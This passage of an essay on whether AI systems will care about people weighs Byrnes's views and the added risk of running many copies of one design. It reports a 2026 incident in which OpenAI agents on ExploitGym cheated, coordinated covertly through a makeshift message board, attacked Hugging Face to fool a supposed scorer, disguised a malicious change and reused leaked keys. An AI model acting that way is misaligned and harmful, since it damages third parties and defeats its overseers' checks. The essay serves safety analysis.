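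This explains why kindness spread, but a drive can outlast the conditions that favoured it. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again, for example. It is less clear whether they would stay kind if nobody could ever hold them to account.

Byrnes argues both sides of this question in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks people behave well largely because they want others to admire them. A superintelligent system with the same desire could brainwash everyone into adoring it, then alter their brains to make them adore it even more. The pessimist also cites Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He can imagine this because it might happen, but a sufficiently powerful system could think of lies that nobody would ever detect.

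The optimist answers that people also take pride in their virtues for their own sake. Some want to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, and they don't plot to brainwash the character into approving of them. Byrnes also worries about getting caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly cares if people think less of him for disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he's right. This suggests that he is motivated more by wanting to be honest than by fear of exposure.

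The pessimist accepts that pride might work for a while, but thinks it needs occasional contact with people who could really disapprove. Without this contact, people tend to start behaving badly. The optimist hopes that engineers could find the mechanism behind this need and adjust it.

The pessimist doubts they could, because learning poses a dilemma. If a system keeps learning from signals of approval, new technology will eventually lead it into situations where those signals no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops learning from them, its old lessons will gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

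Byrnes agrees with the optimist only about motives that develop in the right way. He distinguishes a person who becomes a proud wine expert because friends admire wine experts from one who becomes a proud expert out of a love of wine. He thinks the second kind of pride is more promising for AI, because a system that mainly wants approval can get it by seeming honest. An AGI that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to take pride in being honest.

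He suggests a similar path to compassion. People learn that it is good to have compassionate friends, come to admire compassion, and then take pride in being compassionate themselves. This seems less likely to work for a system so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's compassion. Its designers would have to rely more on the reward for other people's happiness, or give the system this pride while it was still weak and hope it lasted.

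As Hamilton's rule predicts, most parents love their small children, who are powerless against them. Foster parents are a better test, since they look after unrelated children who can do little to reward or punish them. The Bucharest foster families show that such care can be good, although researchers had chosen, trained and supported them. The orphanage staff also had power over unrelated children, many of whom were severely neglected. The neglect may have had more to do with a shortage of staff than a lack of feeling.

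Many pet owners give up money and sleep for animals that could never force them to. Most also eat other animals, so their concern depends on which creatures their social drives respond to. Owners decide where their pets live, whether they breed and when they die. An AI system that cared about us in this way would meet the definition of caring, but most people would want more respect for their own wishes.

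Rulers come closest to having unchecked power. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Critics would object that his government detained opponents without trial. He had to win elections and keep the support of officials, so he is weak evidence about absolute power. Cruel dictators are imperfect evidence too, because people who strongly want power are more likely to get it, and because even dictators needed guards and feared a coup.

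Some people would rather recreate the balance of power than rely on caring to survive without it. A commenter under Byrnes's post, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, suggests making AI systems so averse to risk that they would take a small, certain reward over a gamble on seizing power. The commenter says this works only if cooperation is more likely to be rewarded than rebellion is to succeed, which would not be true for a system powerful enough to be sure of winning. The proposal would also only make uncaring systems easier to live with, without changing their share of all systems.

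### How much of the record a copy keeps

A close copy of human drives would keep part of evolution's refinement, because the same parts already work together in people. It would lose any buffering that depends on circuits the engineers left out, or on living as humans do. The engineers would know what many of its failures might look like, but not how common they would be. A completely new design would lose nearly all of that refinement and knowledge, even if it turned out to be better.

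Uncertainty about a copy raises its expected failure rate, because a rate of 0.5% can't fall by much but could rise a great deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the copied drives fail as rarely as the human ones, in 0.5% of designs, and a 10% chance that the copy has lost something essential and fails in half of them. The expected rate is then

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.45%

which is about eleven times the human rate. The chances are invented, but even a 1% chance of losing something essential would roughly double the expected rate.

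Without a track record like evolution's, engineers who only need to avoid a mind that cares about nobody should expect a larger share of their designs to be uncaring. This increase is fairly certain for the first brain-like AGIs, although its size is unknown. It should be greatest for completely new designs and for systems that could overpower everyone, because human experience is least informative about them. Engineers who need a mind that cares about everyone lose much less by lacking a track record, since evolution has no record of producing such minds reliably. For them, the lack mostly makes the failure rate harder to estimate, and it is unclear whether it also raises the rate they should expect.

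## From separate individuals to copies of one design

Even if engineers knew their failure rate matched the human one, the number would mean something different for an AI system. Every person has a new combination of genes and a new childhood. If 1.2% of people lack ordinary caring, as in the pooled studies that used a clinical checklist, a random million people will include about 12,000 who lack it. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 200. The other 988,000 people can refuse to deal with them, report them or lock them up.

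A developer can train one design and run a million copies of it. Suppose the design has a 1.2% chance of being uncaring and the copies never change. The expected number of uncaring copies is again 12,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. There is a 1.2% chance that it is a million, and then there would be no caring copies to restrain the uncaring ones.

### Why the same average can be more dangerous

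Suppose a fraud succeeds only if a company's accountant and its auditor are both uncaring. If they are two people picked at random, both will be uncaring 0.0144% of the time, or in about one in 7,000 companies. If they are two copies of one design, the chance is 1.2%, or about one in 83. Adding a second human auditor would make the fraud another 83 times rarer, but adding another copy would make no difference.

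Using several designs helps, though it also gives the engineers more chances to fail. If ten designs each have an independent 1.2% chance of being uncaring, the chance that at least one of them is uncaring is

1 − 0.988¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Real designs are not independent, because developers train language models on much of the same human writing, use similar methods, and often build several models from one base model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes all ten designs uncaring, and that each design otherwise has a 0.2% chance of failing on its own. Any given design still has about a 1.2% chance of failing, but if it does, the other nine will probably fail too.

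| A million minds | Average number uncaring | Chance that any are uncaring | Chance that most are uncaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate people | 12,000 | Almost 100% | Almost zero |
| Copies of one design | 12,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Equal numbers of ten independent designs | 12,000 | 11% | Less than one in a billion |
| Equal numbers of ten designs with the shared flaw | 12,000 | 3% | 1% |

Which row is safest depends on how much harm one uncaring design can do. Ten independent designs are much safer than one if the other nine can contain an uncaring one. But if a single uncaring design is enough to cause a catastrophe, ten independent designs are about nine times as dangerous as one. In that case, a shared flaw makes the ten less dangerous because they tend to fail together.

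Replacing designs has a similar effect. A company that switched all its copies to a new, independent design four times a year would go through 40 designs in a decade, and the chance that at least one was uncaring would be 38%. In practice, each new design inherits a lot from the last, so the real chance would probably be lower.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, copies of an AI model misbehaved together on a large scale. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

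OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they all used the same store of software packages and began leaving messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was running the models with reduced safeguards.

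The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on which agents one counts. It was under 4% of all the agents OpenAI launched, about 58% of those that ever used the board, and over 90% of those already on the board when the attack began.

The agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages, because they were copies of one model and started with the results of the same training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Training had also accidentally rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned the reward. During one of the training runs behind the model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they weren't supposed to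 use. OpenAI thinks agents learned to improvise message boards because it had rewarded them for working together through an official tool.

Copies also had the same ideas independently. Other agents had started a message board about five hours before the main one. Two agents separately thought of setting up personal mailboxes. Agents often understood each other's cryptic messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

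They also all wrongly believed, after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they thought the scorer would reject them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool it, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked.

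The attack spread largely through communication. One agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another confirmed that it worked and posted the method. Participation among the agents on the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some agents also handed out work. In a random sample of 30, nine had received assignments that traced to a single coordinator. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

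People also do things in crowds that few of them would do alone. But a crowd of separate people usually contains some who object, and one informant can be enough to stop a crime. A few agents objected. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher asking for access to data. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

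That count comes with a caveat, because the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine one.

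The incident is strong evidence that copies can misbehave together, but nobody measured how many of the agents lacked caring. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect. They could have been completely indifferent to the company, or they could have had some concern for it that was too weak to outweigh a strong drive to finish the task. The agents also shared a design and communicated with each other, so their 700 decisions are much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

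Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others, and a few described this in their reasoning as altruistic. This resembles the human habit of caring about one's own group and ignoring outsiders. It could equally result from training in collaboration, and other agents had put heavy pressure on some of the volunteers.

### How far copies can drift apart

Most copies of the research model never used the message board, so identical copies can behave very differently in different circumstances. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

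Instructions may matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers' systems. This drop probably shows how well instructions can control behaviour, rather than a difference in what the copies care about.

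Memories and continued learning could produce deeper differences. If a brain-like AGI keeps learning after its release, as Byrnes expects, two copies in different jobs might end up like identical twins who grew up apart. Some copies might stop caring while others continued.

This would spread the risk less than one might hope. Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies, which is 1 if they are always both caring or both uncaring, and 0 if they are independent. The uncaring share of n copies is then as unpredictable as it would be among

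n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent minds. For a very large n, this is about 1/ρ. If separate lives reduced the correlation to 0.5, a million copies would spread the risk only as well as two independent minds. At 0.1 they would do as well as ten. To match even a village of a thousand separate people, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.001.

Drift also weakens any guarantee that came with the original design. Even if a team checked the first copy carefully, a copy with a year of its own memories is no longer quite the system they checked.

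### What copying makes easier

Two kind parents can have a callous child, because every child is a new mixture of genes. AI developers don't face this problem, since they can make exact copies. If a team establishes that one design cares, the result applies to every copy that hasn't changed since, whereas they would have to examine each of a million people separately.

Repairs can spread just as widely. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work using that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. No society could find and stop all its callous people in three days. The shutdown wasn't quite complete, though, as OpenAI found another version from the same family still running on 29 July.

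A shutdown also doesn't remove what the copies have left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, with different later training, found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store. Bad behaviour can therefore pass from one design to another even if the two share no fault. A faulty update would also reach every copy as quickly as a good one.

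Copies can also give earlier warning of a fault. Someone who catches a con man learns little about his neighbours, but someone who catches one copy misbehaving has reason to suspect all the others. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a fault on any given day, the chance that at least one reveals it on the first day is about 63%. This advantage would disappear if every copy waited for the same opportunity to misbehave, because there might be no early case to catch.

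Someone also has to act on the warning. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping it. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

Engineers can also add variety on purpose. They could have separate teams train designs on different data with different reward functions, then give the designs jobs in which they check each other. The accountant and the auditor would no longer be copies of the same system. But each design would need its own tests and repairs, so a team with a fixed budget would know less about each one. Extra designs are worth having only if they fail for different reasons and can restrain one another.

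Variety also matters when the goal is a mind that cares about everyone. Most people care mainly about their own families and friends, but these differ from person to person, so nearly everyone matters to somebody. If a million copies all cared about the same limited group, everyone outside it would matter to none of them. It would be better if each copy cared about the people it worked for, since those people would vary, but anyone without an AI system working for them would still be left out.

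Copying a finished design doesn't change the engineers' error rate, the share of designs that lack caring, because a design either cares or doesn't before anyone copies it. But copying makes a given error rate more dangerous wherever safety depends on caring minds restraining uncaring ones. Engineers who want to run one design everywhere would need a rate well below the human rate to be equally safe. They can concentrate their checks and repairs on a few designs, which probably helps them lower the rate, whether they want a mind that cares about somebody or one that cares about everyone. How much this helps is uncertain, and depends on whether they find and act on the faults before the copies are everywhere.
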